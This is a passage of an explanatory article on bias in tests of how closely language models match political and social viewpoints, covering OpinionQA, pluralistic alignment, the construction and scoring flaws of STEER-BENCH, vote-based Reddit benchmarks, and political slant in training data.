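# Bias in tests of whether language models match political and social viewpoints

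## What it means to test a model's match with a viewpoint

Viewpoint-matching tests measure how closely a large language model's answers agree with those of a stated political or social group. A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing a fragment according to those probabilities. When given a survey question with lettered options, it will return a letter, whether or not it holds opinions. Researchers then compare its answers with those of real people, such as the adults of a country or the regular users of an online forum.

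People test how well models match viewpoints partly for practical reasons. Pollsters want to try out a questionnaire on a model before they pay for human respondents, and companies want one assistant that can serve users who disagree. Both need to know how good the match is, but contested questions, unlike those on a mathematics exam, have no answer key.

Testers often steer the model, which means changing its answers toward a target viewpoint. The easiest method is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of a group or holder of a view, such as "Pretend you are a Democrat." This works on any model that a tester can type into, but the model receives only the label, and the rest of the answer comes from associations in its training text.

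In-context examples are sample questions and answers placed in the prompt to give the model more information. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) supplied five other survey questions, each with the target group's real distribution of answers. The examples don't change the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute probabilities.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested a fine-tuned system called OpinionGPT. OpinionGPT's developers trained a separate add-on for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, so "German" in that system means whoever answers questions on that forum.

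### Four separate questions

Someone who says a model "is liberal" may mean any of several things. One is its default lean, the political direction of its answers when nobody has asked for a viewpoint. Another is its match with a particular group, which can be good for one group and poor for another. A third is steerability, which is how far and how accurately the model can be steered. A fourth is neutrality, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

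A result on one of these is weak evidence about the rest. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models the same roll-call votes, court cases and survey questions that American legislators, judges and voters had faced. The models appeared moderate overall because their strongly partisan answers on separate topics offset each other. One model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Many human moderates also hold such a mix of views, but you can't predict a model's answer on a given topic from an average lean near the centre.

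Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) write in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that for default lean and steerability, "neither implies the other". A model may favour one side unprompted and still take the other side faithfully on request. They therefore count a question as steerable only if the model follows instructions toward both sides, because a model that always gives the liberal answer would appear to follow instructions perfectly if it were only asked to be liberal.

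Neutrality differs from other viewpoints because there is no group of people whose answers a model should match. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible even in principle, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Testers therefore use substitute measures. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), for example, defines neutrality by whether people on opposing sides approve of the same reply.

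### OpinionQA

Many later tests follow the method of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew had recorded respondents' answers along with their party, income, religion and age, so the researchers had the spread of answers for the US public and for 60 groups within it. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability of each option letter to get a spread of answers for each model.

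To compare two spreads they used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability-shifting that turns one into the other when the options sit in order on a line. The score for a question with N options is

match = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

averaged over all questions. Suppose that everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that puts all its probability one step away scores 0.67, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. A cruder measure would treat the two errors as equal.

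All nine models are long out of date, so the findings are historical. No model matched the American public as well as the least typical of the 60 groups did. For most models, the gap with the public was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models, which are trained only to predict internet text, came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's models with additional training on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and well-off respondents. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, the widowed and Mormons.

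Text-davinci-003, the most recent of the feedback-trained models, matched liberals better than conservatives, but it matched both groups less well than the base model, davinci. It scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, while davinci scored 0.774 and 0.773. The usual summary, that human feedback moved the models left, leaves out this drop with both groups. The scores fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, including approval of Joe Biden, on which real Democrats differ. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature of the group.

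Prompting the models to answer as members of a particular group helped little. The researchers tested this on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, giving the group label as the answer to an earlier survey question, stating it in a line of biography, or instructing the model to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever prompt worked best, which raises the models' scores. Most models matched the groups somewhat better, but the improvement was roughly the same for every group, and none of the gaps between groups disappeared.

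Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a probe and warned against blindly optimising for it, since a given use may not call for a perfect match with public opinion.

### Three aims and one divided community

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three aims that a use of a language model may call for.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the model's output should equal W(x), the set of all answers that have some evidence behind them or that a significant share of people agree with.

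Steerable pluralism means answering as a chosen group or from a chosen perspective. Given a prompt x and an attribute a, the model's reply should faithfully reflect a.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each possible answer as often as a given population does.

Take an invented community in which 60% of members want a higher minimum wage, 25% would leave it alone and 15% would abolish it.

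| Aim | Output that meets it |
|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that sets out all three positions |
| Steerable, with "supporter of a higher minimum wage" as the target | The case for a rise, every time |
| Distributional, with the community as the population | Over 100 runs, about 60 answers for a rise, 25 for no change, 15 for abolition |

A match is harder to define when the model is steered toward a whole community, because an instruction to answer as a member does not specify which member. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a population can remain divided even after the model has conditioned on it. Test builders commonly treat the group's most common answer as the correct one and score the model on majority-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which it picks that answer.

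A model that says "raise it" on every run gets full marks. But its answers are split 100/0/0 where the community's are split 60/25/15, so 40% of its probability is misplaced and both minority views are missing. A model that answered in the community's real proportions would agree with the key only 60% of the time. Scoring against individual members doesn't help, because the model that repeats the majority view agrees with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time and the proportional model only 44.5% (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). Any score that counts agreement one answer at a time gives the higher mark to the model that always repeats the majority view. The key would also be the same for a community that was 95% in favour.

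In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about gun control and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and the rest were divided among the other five viewpoints.

Majority scoring is still common. STEER-BENCH, a test drawn from opposing online communities, scores answers against a single key. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, turned OpinionQA into a majority-answer test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found the group's most common answer 66.3% of the time. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reached 72.3% after training that gave a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. These figures are useful to someone who wants to know which option would win a vote within the group, but they don't measure how divided the group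 is, and the training doesn't reward the model for preserving a minority view.

Judging steering by the size of its effect can also mislead. Suppose the unsteered model backs the rise on 30% of runs and a persona prompt lifts that to 95%. The displacement, the distance steering moves the model from its default position, is 65 points. But the measure that matters is proximity, how close the steered model ends up to the target. The gap to the true 60% has grown from 30 points to 35. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends reporting the gap before steering minus the gap after it, which here is −5 points.

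A model can match the overall result perfectly and still make large errors about each group. If two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two rates, its overall rate is still 50%, the same as the real one.

Overton pluralism can slide into false balance, steering can produce stereotypes, and a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population voices it. Sorensen and colleagues add that one model may be unable to meet all three aims. Disagreement over how alignment training, the stage that makes a model a helpful assistant, changes the spread of answers supports this. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is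 a perfect match, and the distance also rose in most other comparisons. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examines the loss of variety in open-ended answers and attributes most of it to the removal of poor content and to longer replies that each combine several views. Combining views in this way would make a model worse by the distributional aim but better by the Overton aim.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to rate how well replies from eight language models represented the rater's own view. On average, the replies covered about 39% of the distinct viewpoints on a question. Models with better coverage tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had judged more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). This is weak evidence because the comparison included only seven models, but it is plausible that a bland centrist reply would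 avoid offending people while leaving out most of their views.

Fine-tuning appears to correct the collapse onto one answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned four models on human answers to three opinion surveys. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the variety of answers came within 10% of the human level for a typical question and group. However, a model can vary its answers as much as people do and still favour the wrong ones.

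### What "bias" can mean here

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that "political bias" usually means a departure from neutrality, which no one can measure without an agreed neutral point. The field also lacks a clear definition of the term, according to *Only a Little to the Left* (2025).

Some narrower meanings of "bias" are still usable. The simplest is misrepresentation, in which the model's answers differ systematically from a human reference, meaning independent evidence of what the group thinks, such as a survey of its members. This includes amplification, when a trait appears more strongly in the model's output than in the people or text it is meant to reflect. For example, 60% support might become 95%. Unequal treatment is a separate meaning, and testing for it doesn't require a survey. Testers use paired prompts,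 which are identical except for the political side they take. Treating both sides the same is not always the right standard, however, because the evidence for two claims is not always equally good.

The test itself can also be biased. *Only a Little to the Left* reports that the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, exaggerates the lean of certain models, and that rewording the prompts changes the result considerably. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether a lean comes from the model or the test.

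Bias can enter a test at every stage. The source text may come from the most vocal members of a community. The answer key may reduce a divided group to its majority view, or it may consist of silver labels, which are answers produced by a model instead of by people and treated as correct. The method used to steer the model toward a viewpoint may produce a stereotype, and the wording of the questions or the list of options may push answers to one side. A model grader, which is a language model used to score another model's answers, can have its own bias. If a similar model wrote the answer key, the grader may share that model's mistakes and count them as correct.

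## How a test is built from opposing online communities

Pollsters do not survey the members of an online forum for people who never want children, so a test of whether a model can answer as they would has no survey answers to compare against. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own subject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the comments into questions and an answer key. The key therefore contains GPT-4o's reading of what forum members wrote, not the members' own answers to the questions.

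### From threads to an answer key

The researchers used their own knowledge and a language model to choose 30 pairs of subreddits that discuss the same subject from different standpoints. The pairs cover 19 domains. Some pairs represent opposing beliefs, such as r/Feminism and r/MensRights or r/atheism and r/Christianity. Others are for owners of rival games consoles or supporters of Real Madrid and Barcelona.

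The researchers collected posts and comments from 2024, dropped posts with fewer than five comments, and removed comments that moderators had acted on. They capped the larger community in each pair at three times the size of the smaller one. A program called BERTopic then sorted each pair's pooled text into topics. They kept a topic if each side had contributed at least 200 comments on it, up to 20 topics per pair, which left 347 topics.

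For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-4o the topic's keywords and 50 comments from each side. They replaced the subreddits' names with "r/A" and "r/B" and told the model not to rely on background knowledge. In a single reply, GPT-4o wrote three open-ended questions, with a short answer from each side, and two multiple-choice questions with four options. For each multiple-choice question, it also marked the option that each side would pick, and these marks are the silver labels. The researchers repeated this four times per topic, with new comments each time.

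Two of the researchers, He and Lerman, had already used much of this method in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024). There too, a model read samples of comments from several communities and wrote questions meant to draw different responses, under the same instruction to ignore what it already knew. The output was used to fine-tune a separate model for each community, whereas STEER-BENCH uses its questions to test models. STEER-BENCH also builds on *ComPO* (2024), which collected community-level preferences from Reddit in five domains and trained a model that receives the community's identity as part of its input. Human and model judges preferred its replies to those of models trained without that information.

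The exam has eight multiple-choice questions on each of 347 topics, or 2,776 in all. Each question has one answer key for each community, which gives the 5,552 items that Chen and colleagues report. The researchers then discarded answers such as "not discussed" or "unclear", and their counts for the 30 pairs of communities add up to 5,441. The items come in twos with identical wording, so they carry less information than 5,441 separate questions would.

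Only 671 of those items, about 12%, are in the politics domain, compared with 907 in gaming and sports. Politics, gender, religion, news, social issues, the environment and abortion together make up about half of the items, so a model's overall score depends as much on topics such as diets, cars and football as on political and social viewpoints.

### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models: three versions of Meta's Llama 3, five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Developers have since replaced all of them. Each model answered under five conditions: with no steering, with 12 in-context examples from other topics, with the subreddit's name, with 12 examples from the same topic, and with both the name and the same-topic examples. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of answers that agreed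 with the silver labels.

| Model | No steering | Other-topic examples | Name | Same-topic examples | Same-topic examples and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
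| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

The best result was about 65%, compared with 81% for people. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Most models did better with examples from the same topic than with the name alone, but the two Claude models did best with only the name. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude had already learned in training what these subreddits are like. Raising the number of examples from 12 to 36 made almost no difference to the larger models.

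With four options, random guessing scores 25%, but that is a poor baseline for this test. An unsteered model has no idea which community the tester has in mind, so it answers the same way for both. If the two keys always differed, it could be right for only one side at a time and could not average more than 50%. Eight of the 13 models did better than that with no steering at all, so GPT-4o must sometimes have given both communities the same answer. If it did so on a share s of the questions, the highest possible unsteered score is

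s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.9% without steering, so s must be at least 0.098, or roughly 0.08 after allowing for the discarded keys. The true share is probably higher, because the formula assumes the model never chose an option missing from both sides' keys. The best steering method raised Llama's score by about ten points from this baseline, a smaller gain than a rise from 25% to 65% would be.

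Some of the published details need correcting. Mistral 7B's overall score of 64.2% with same-topic examples cannot be right, because its scores in the 19 separate domains under that condition never exceed 63.0%. The researchers cite this overall score as evidence that the model depends heavily on what the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite problem, with an overall score of 43.2% that is lower than its score in every domain. The prompt templates are also confusing, because the one labelled for examples alone includes the subreddit's name, while the one labelled for examples plus the name omits it. If the labels are accurate, the last two columns of the table are swapped.

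On abortion, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.2% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1%, a spread of 53 points. The domain has only two topics and 32 items, so these scores represent 26 and 9 correct answers. That is too little data to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that controversial domains require a grasp of ideology that only some models have. The weakest models were also far behind on uncontroversial subjects such as diet, where the spread was 42 points. The two abortion topics may not even concern the political dispute. Their keywords include "weeks", "feel", "support" and "baby", along with several words like "it" and "with", which sounds more like people discussing their own pregnancies than arguing over the law.

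The researchers also fine-tuned five of the smaller models on GPT-4o's open-ended questions and answers, which mostly worked less well than putting examples in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 56.5% after fine-tuning and 60.7% with examples, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.9% and 55.5%. Only the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, clearly improved, from 34.0% to 37.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small amount of training data, and the counts for individual communities support this explanation. r/republicans had 93 training examples and r/democrats had 201, because the researchers added examples on topics that only one side discussed, and r/democrats had far more of those. A difference in how well the two fine-tuned models match their communities could therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the difficulty of the viewpoint.

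### What the human check covered

Four volunteers who knew Reddit well checked a sample of GPT-4o's work. For each topic, they saw two open-ended questions and had to say which subreddit each response came from. They also answered one multiple-choice question as a member of a given subreddit would. The researchers dropped topics that a volunteer did not know and combined the remaining votes into a human answer key, giving half weight to votes from volunteers who were only "maybe" familiar with the topic.

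They measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.712 among the four volunteers and 0.815 between the human key and GPT-4o's key. Both are good by the usual standards. If the two choices were equally common, a kappa of 0.815 would mean that the two keys agreed about 91% of the time.

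The kappa of 0.815 is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that human experts reach 81% accuracy against the silver labels. With two equally common options, 81% accuracy would give a kappa of only 0.62. The 81% may be the kappa restated as a percentage, in which case people did better than the headline comparison suggests.

The comparison is also uneven because the models chose among four options, while the volunteers chose between two, one from each side's key. One sample question, about a 2024 debate over whether a woman alone in a forest would rather meet a man or a bear, reads "What comparison is often made between bears and men in this discussion?" A volunteer answering for r/Feminism has to choose between "danger level" and "sexual violence". The question tests what was in a particular batch of comments more than what feminists think.

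Telling two communities apart is easier than representing either of them. A crude stereotype of r/Feminism would pass this check, because a volunteer could easily tell which of the two subreddits it belonged to. To find out whether GPT-4o's answers are typical, the researchers would have had to ask members for their own answers, or at least show the volunteers the range of views in the comments.

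### What happens when a model writes the key

A silver label can be wrong, and the effect on a score depends on whether the tested model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the label. Take a question with two options, and suppose that GPT-4o marks the wrong one with probability e. A model that truly matches the community on a share p of the questions gets a point when it and the key are both right, and also when they are both wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4o's, then

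observed match = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With an error rate of 10%, a true match of 90% appears as 82%, and a true match of 80% appears as 74%. Every score moves toward 50% and the gaps between models shrink by a fifth, but their order stays the same. Random error like this is tolerable if the aim is only to rank models or methods.

The real questions have four options, so a model's wrong answer will not always match a wrong answer in the key. If mistakes fall evenly across the three wrong options, the second term becomes (1 − p)e/3. In practice, the tempting wrong answer is probably the other community's, in which case the two-option formula is a fair approximation.

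The 81% for people could be the highest score that any independent model could expect. A model that matched the community perfectly would score 1 − e. If the volunteers were always right and agreed with GPT-4o 81% of the time, e would be 19%, and a perfect model would be expected to score 81%. Under that assumption, the best model's 64.6% corresponds to a true match of about 74%. If GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed 91% of the time, it corresponds to about 68%. In both cases the models fall well short of matching the community, so label errors don't explain away the researchers' main finding.

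Shared errors do more damage, because they can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose GPT-4o has marked 10% of the questions wrongly. Model A makes mistakes unrelated to GPT-4o's and truly matches the community on 80% of all questions, so it scores 74%. Model B is right on 80% of the correctly marked questions but repeats GPT-4o's mistake on all the others. Its true match is 72% (0.8 × 0.9), yet it scores 82%, eight points above Model A, because the key counts each shared mistake as correct.

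Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-4o labels may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. The results are consistent with this bias but don't prove it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, had the highest score in seven of the 19 domains with same-topic examples, more than any other model. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B had slightly higher overall scores, so any advantage is not overwhelming. Having people label a few hundred questions would settle the matter by showing whether GPT-4o-mini loses more points than the other models when human labels replace GPT-4o's.

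The in-context examples are circular in a more direct way. GPT-4o wrote the responses used in the same-topic examples, in fewer than 32 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), although the researchers describe them as "the community's own responses". Three of the 12 examples for any question come from the same GPT-4o reply, and so the same batch of comments, as the question itself. The examples therefore show a model how GPT-4o summarised the community, and the model is then scored on how well it matches GPT-4o's summary. Part of the gain from same-topic examples must come from this. Using raw comments that GPT-4o had not seen would have been a cleaner test.

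Hiding the subreddits' names was meant to prevent another kind of circularity, in which GPT-4o relies on what it learned in training about r/Conservative, for example, instead of on the comments. This was worth doing, but a model can often identify a community from the text alone. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), a larger Reddit test, asked models to choose which community a thread came from, given a list of candidates. GPT-4o got 84% right when given the text and members' votes, and it kept 92% of that accuracy without the votes. With 50 comments from each side, it would have had little difficulty telling a forum for atheists from one for Christians, even with the names hidden.

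*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o can identify the comments a community values, using 75,000 comments that members of 15 subreddits wrote in 2016 and 2017. GPT-4o had to tell comments with a score in the community's top 5% from those below the 70th percentile. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one, for which guessing gives 0.50. GPT-4o reached 0.58, and 0.62 when it was also given the community's description and the comment being replied to. With basic prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. ModernBERT, a far smaller model trained separately on each community, reached 0.74.

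This evidence about STEER-BENCH is only indirect, because people upvote jokes and inside references as well as opinions, and summarising 50 comments is a different task from guessing which one was popular. But it weakens the assumption that a general-purpose model can learn a community's norms from a description and a few examples. Goyal and colleagues also found political forums the easiest to predict, so the problem may be smaller for political viewpoints than for others.

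### Who is missing from the text

However accurately someone reads the comments, they can learn only about the people who wrote them. In 2025, 26% of American adults used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). About 40% of college graduates used it, compared with 15% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Men, people under 30 and Democrats were also more likely to use it. Among people who regularly got news on Reddit, 67% were men, 85% were under 50 and only 2% were 65 or older, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Sixty-three percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 34% were Republicans or leaned Republican.

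STEER-BENCH gives each side its own forum, which reduces the effect of the surplus of Democrats. The shortage of older users is harder to correct. If so few of Reddit's regular news readers are over 65, r/Conservative and r/Liberal probably both lack the retired people who make up a large part of either side's voters. A test built from Reddit could not have revealed the poor match between language models and people over 65 that Santurkar and colleagues found. A good score on the r/republicans questions is evidence that a model matches that forum, so a careful tester would not report it as a match with Republicans in general.

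STEER-BENCH samples comments rather than people, so a forum's most active writers also count for far more than its other members. On most discussion sites, a small minority of members writes most of the text. If 5% of a forum's members write 60% of its comments, about 30 of the 50 comments that GPT-4o reads will come from that 5%, and the majority who write nothing will have no influence on the key. Chen and colleagues report how many comments each pair of subreddits produced but not how many people wrote them, so the size of this effect is unknown. Limiting the sample to one comment per author would have been an easy way to reduce it. The sampling, as described, also ignores votes, so a visitor's comment that the members disliked counts as much as one they liked.

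Moderators also shape the sample by removing comments and banning people. The researchers excluded comments that moderators had acted on, which removes spam and abuse but also removes dissent in forums that ban dissenters. Bans seem to be a concern in at least some of these forums. One of the topics BERTopic found in r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives had "mods", "banned", "rules" and "moderation" among its keywords, and the feminist and men's rights pair had a similar topic. The resulting key describes the views that moderators allow, which may be more uniform than the views of everyone who reads the forum. Lin and Wei suggest using moderation logs to refine such tests, and the logs could also be used to measure how much moderation narrows the range of views.

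The 200-comment rule also removes any topic that only one side talks about, although what a group chooses to talk about is a large part of its outlook. If one forum discusses border security every day and the other hardly mentions it, the rule removes that topic. Some of the remaining topics are odd. In more than 20 of the 30 pairs, at least one topic consists of people arguing about commenting, with keywords such as "post", "downvoted" and "troll". The pair on electric vehicles and car reviews has a topic about Trump, Biden and the Democrats.

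Chen and colleagues concede that treating each domain as two opposing communities oversimplifies it, since many disagreements run along a continuum. Some of the pairs are not really opposites either. r/antiwork and r/WorkReform both consist largely of people unhappy with how employers treat them, and their shared topics include unions, low pay and billionaires. Similarly, someone can follow a keto diet for their health without disagreeing with vegans. The test still needs each pair to disagree, and the researchers told GPT-4o to look for questions the two sides would answer differently.

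Choosing questions on which two communities disagree makes them look further apart than they are. If 55% of one forum supports a policy and 45% of the other does, the forums are ten points apart, but an answer key that records only the majority view treats them as opposites. A model then gets full marks by saying yes every time for the first forum and no every time for the second. The test also leaves out most questions on which both sides would have given similar answers. If two communities agree on 70 out of 100 issues and the test covers only the other 30, a model that portrays them as disagreeing about everything loses no marks. The unsteered scores show that some questions with shared answers remain, but only because GPT-4o did not always follow the instruction. A fairer test would sample questions without regard to the answers and score both those on which the communities agree and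 those on which they disagree.

Amplification in a test of this kind most likely arises because forceful writers, moderation, majority answer keys and the search for contrast all exaggerate the communities' views, even if GPT-4o is not prejudiced. Language models can add to the effect. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites several studies finding that models over-represent the common perspectives in their training data and lose the rarer ones. Prompted models also tend to exaggerate a group's views, and on STEER-BENCH an exaggerated answer would often be marked correct. Chen and colleagues warn that models may learn, reinforce or amplify biases in the data, and they call for further auditing before such models are relied on where the stakes are high. Their test cannot be used for that auditing because it does not measure the communities independently of the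 text and GPT-4o.

### Keys taken from members' votes

The main argument for STEER-BENCH's method is scale. One model call produces five questions with answers for both sides, so the researchers could cover 59 communities that no survey reaches. There are 59 rather than 60 because r/science appears in two pairs. Recruiting enough members of each community would have been slow and expensive. Using text from 2024 also reduced the chance that the tested models had been trained on it, though this advantage fades with time. The researchers have published the questions, and the training data of a 2026 model may include both the questions and the original threads.

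Lin and Wei built an even larger test, CommunityBench, without relying on a model's opinion of who would say what. It has 12,149 items from 6,919 communities. The options are real comments, and the answer key comes from votes. Reddit shows only a comment's net score, so a score of +5 might mean ten votes for and five against, or 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei therefore estimated each comment's upvotes and downvotes from its score and the share of upvotes on the whole post, then converted these estimates into a share of support for each option. GPT-4o wrote the community descriptions that the tested models read, but it did not decide the answers.

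On CommunityBench, the best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the community's favourite option 40% of the time, with four options on average. The same model came last on STEER-BENCH, with scores close to guessing. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a lack of English text in its training, but the CommunityBench result makes that unlikely. The two teams may not have used the same release of the model. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 scored 31.6% on STEER-BENCH with no steering, while most other models scored over 50%, so it may well have had trouble with the answer format instead.

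Lin and Wei also measured how divided the communities were. Average entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes were spread, was 1.54, about what three equally popular options would give. A unanimous vote would give 0, and four equally popular options would give 2. The figure somewhat overstates natural disagreement because the researchers chose options that differed in tone and popularity. But it suggests that allowing only one correct answer per question, as STEER-BENCH does, discards a great deal of information about disagreement within a community. When models had to predict the whole spread of votes, none identified the most popular option more than 35% of the time.

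Votes are also a flawed answer key, because anyone with an account can cast them and people upvote comments for wit as well as agreement. Models tested on CommunityBench did worse on small communities than on popular ones. STEER-BENCH is less likely to reveal this weakness because its 200-comment rule favours busy forums. I wouldn't rely on either kind of answer key alone to test political viewpoints.

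 A human survey of even a few of these communities would show how far each one is off.

Newer models still have this problem. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on real reactions to 2,166 news articles about the coronavirus in 207 subreddits during 2020. Each model wrote a comment on an article, sometimes with the subreddit's name and sometimes without. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of both the real and the simulated comments. People checked a sample of these labels and accepted 96.6% of them.

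Giving the models a community's name helped them reproduce its general attitude, such as whether it was gloomier than others. It helped much less with reactions to particular events. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude to an article 59% of the time without the name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 63% to 62%. Adding the name also made the models represent some communities better and others worse. STEER-BENCH reports its main results as averages over many communities, which would hide such declines.

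## How training on one side's text changes a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and news. In post-training, it learns from example conversations and from judgements about which of two replies is better. Customers can then fine-tune the finished model on their own material. Political text can enter at each of these points. Training on it changes the model's weights, so it affects answers even when nobody asks for a viewpoint.

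### Political content in the training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-leaning text generally moved them right, but mostly not far. The biggest shift they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 to 10. Training for longer and on more text did not push the model to either end of the scale.

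Both models are long obsolete and the Political Compass Test is unreliable, so the effect on practical tasks is more informative than the distances. Feng and colleagues turned the altered versions of RoBERTa into hate-speech detectors. The versions trained on left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit text differed by less than half a point in overall accuracy, but they differed more on hate speech against particular groups. The left-leaning version scored 1.8 points higher on hate speech against Black people, and the right-leaning version scored 1.7 points higher on hate speech against white people.

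Feng and colleagues chose their training text for its slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the slant of ordinary training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the published training datasets of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

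| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
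| Preference pairs | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Post-training data contains less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The percentages are rough. About 94% of Dolma's documents count as neutral, so if the labelling models wrongly flagged one in 100 of those, about a sixth of all flagged documents would be errors. In a check on news articles, the models missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the true imbalance larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets found an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining datasets where Ceron and colleagues could run it.

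The models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the data across the pairings of model and dataset. Pythia had the weakest correlation, at 0.66, which could have arisen by chance.

This evidence that a model gets its views from its own training data is weaker than it sounds. Each correlation is based on eight points, and the four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with the dataset it learned from, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the other dataset must be at least 0.77, even though the model never saw it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the link doesn't prove causation. The comparison does establish that OLMo 3 had the same leanings before post-training, and that post-training mostly made them stronger.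 So post-training can't be the only source of a left-leaning default.

### Lean in reward models

Many developers use a reward model in post-training, a separate model that scores replies. The main model learns to write replies that score well, so if the reward model leans toward one side, training pushes the main model the same way.

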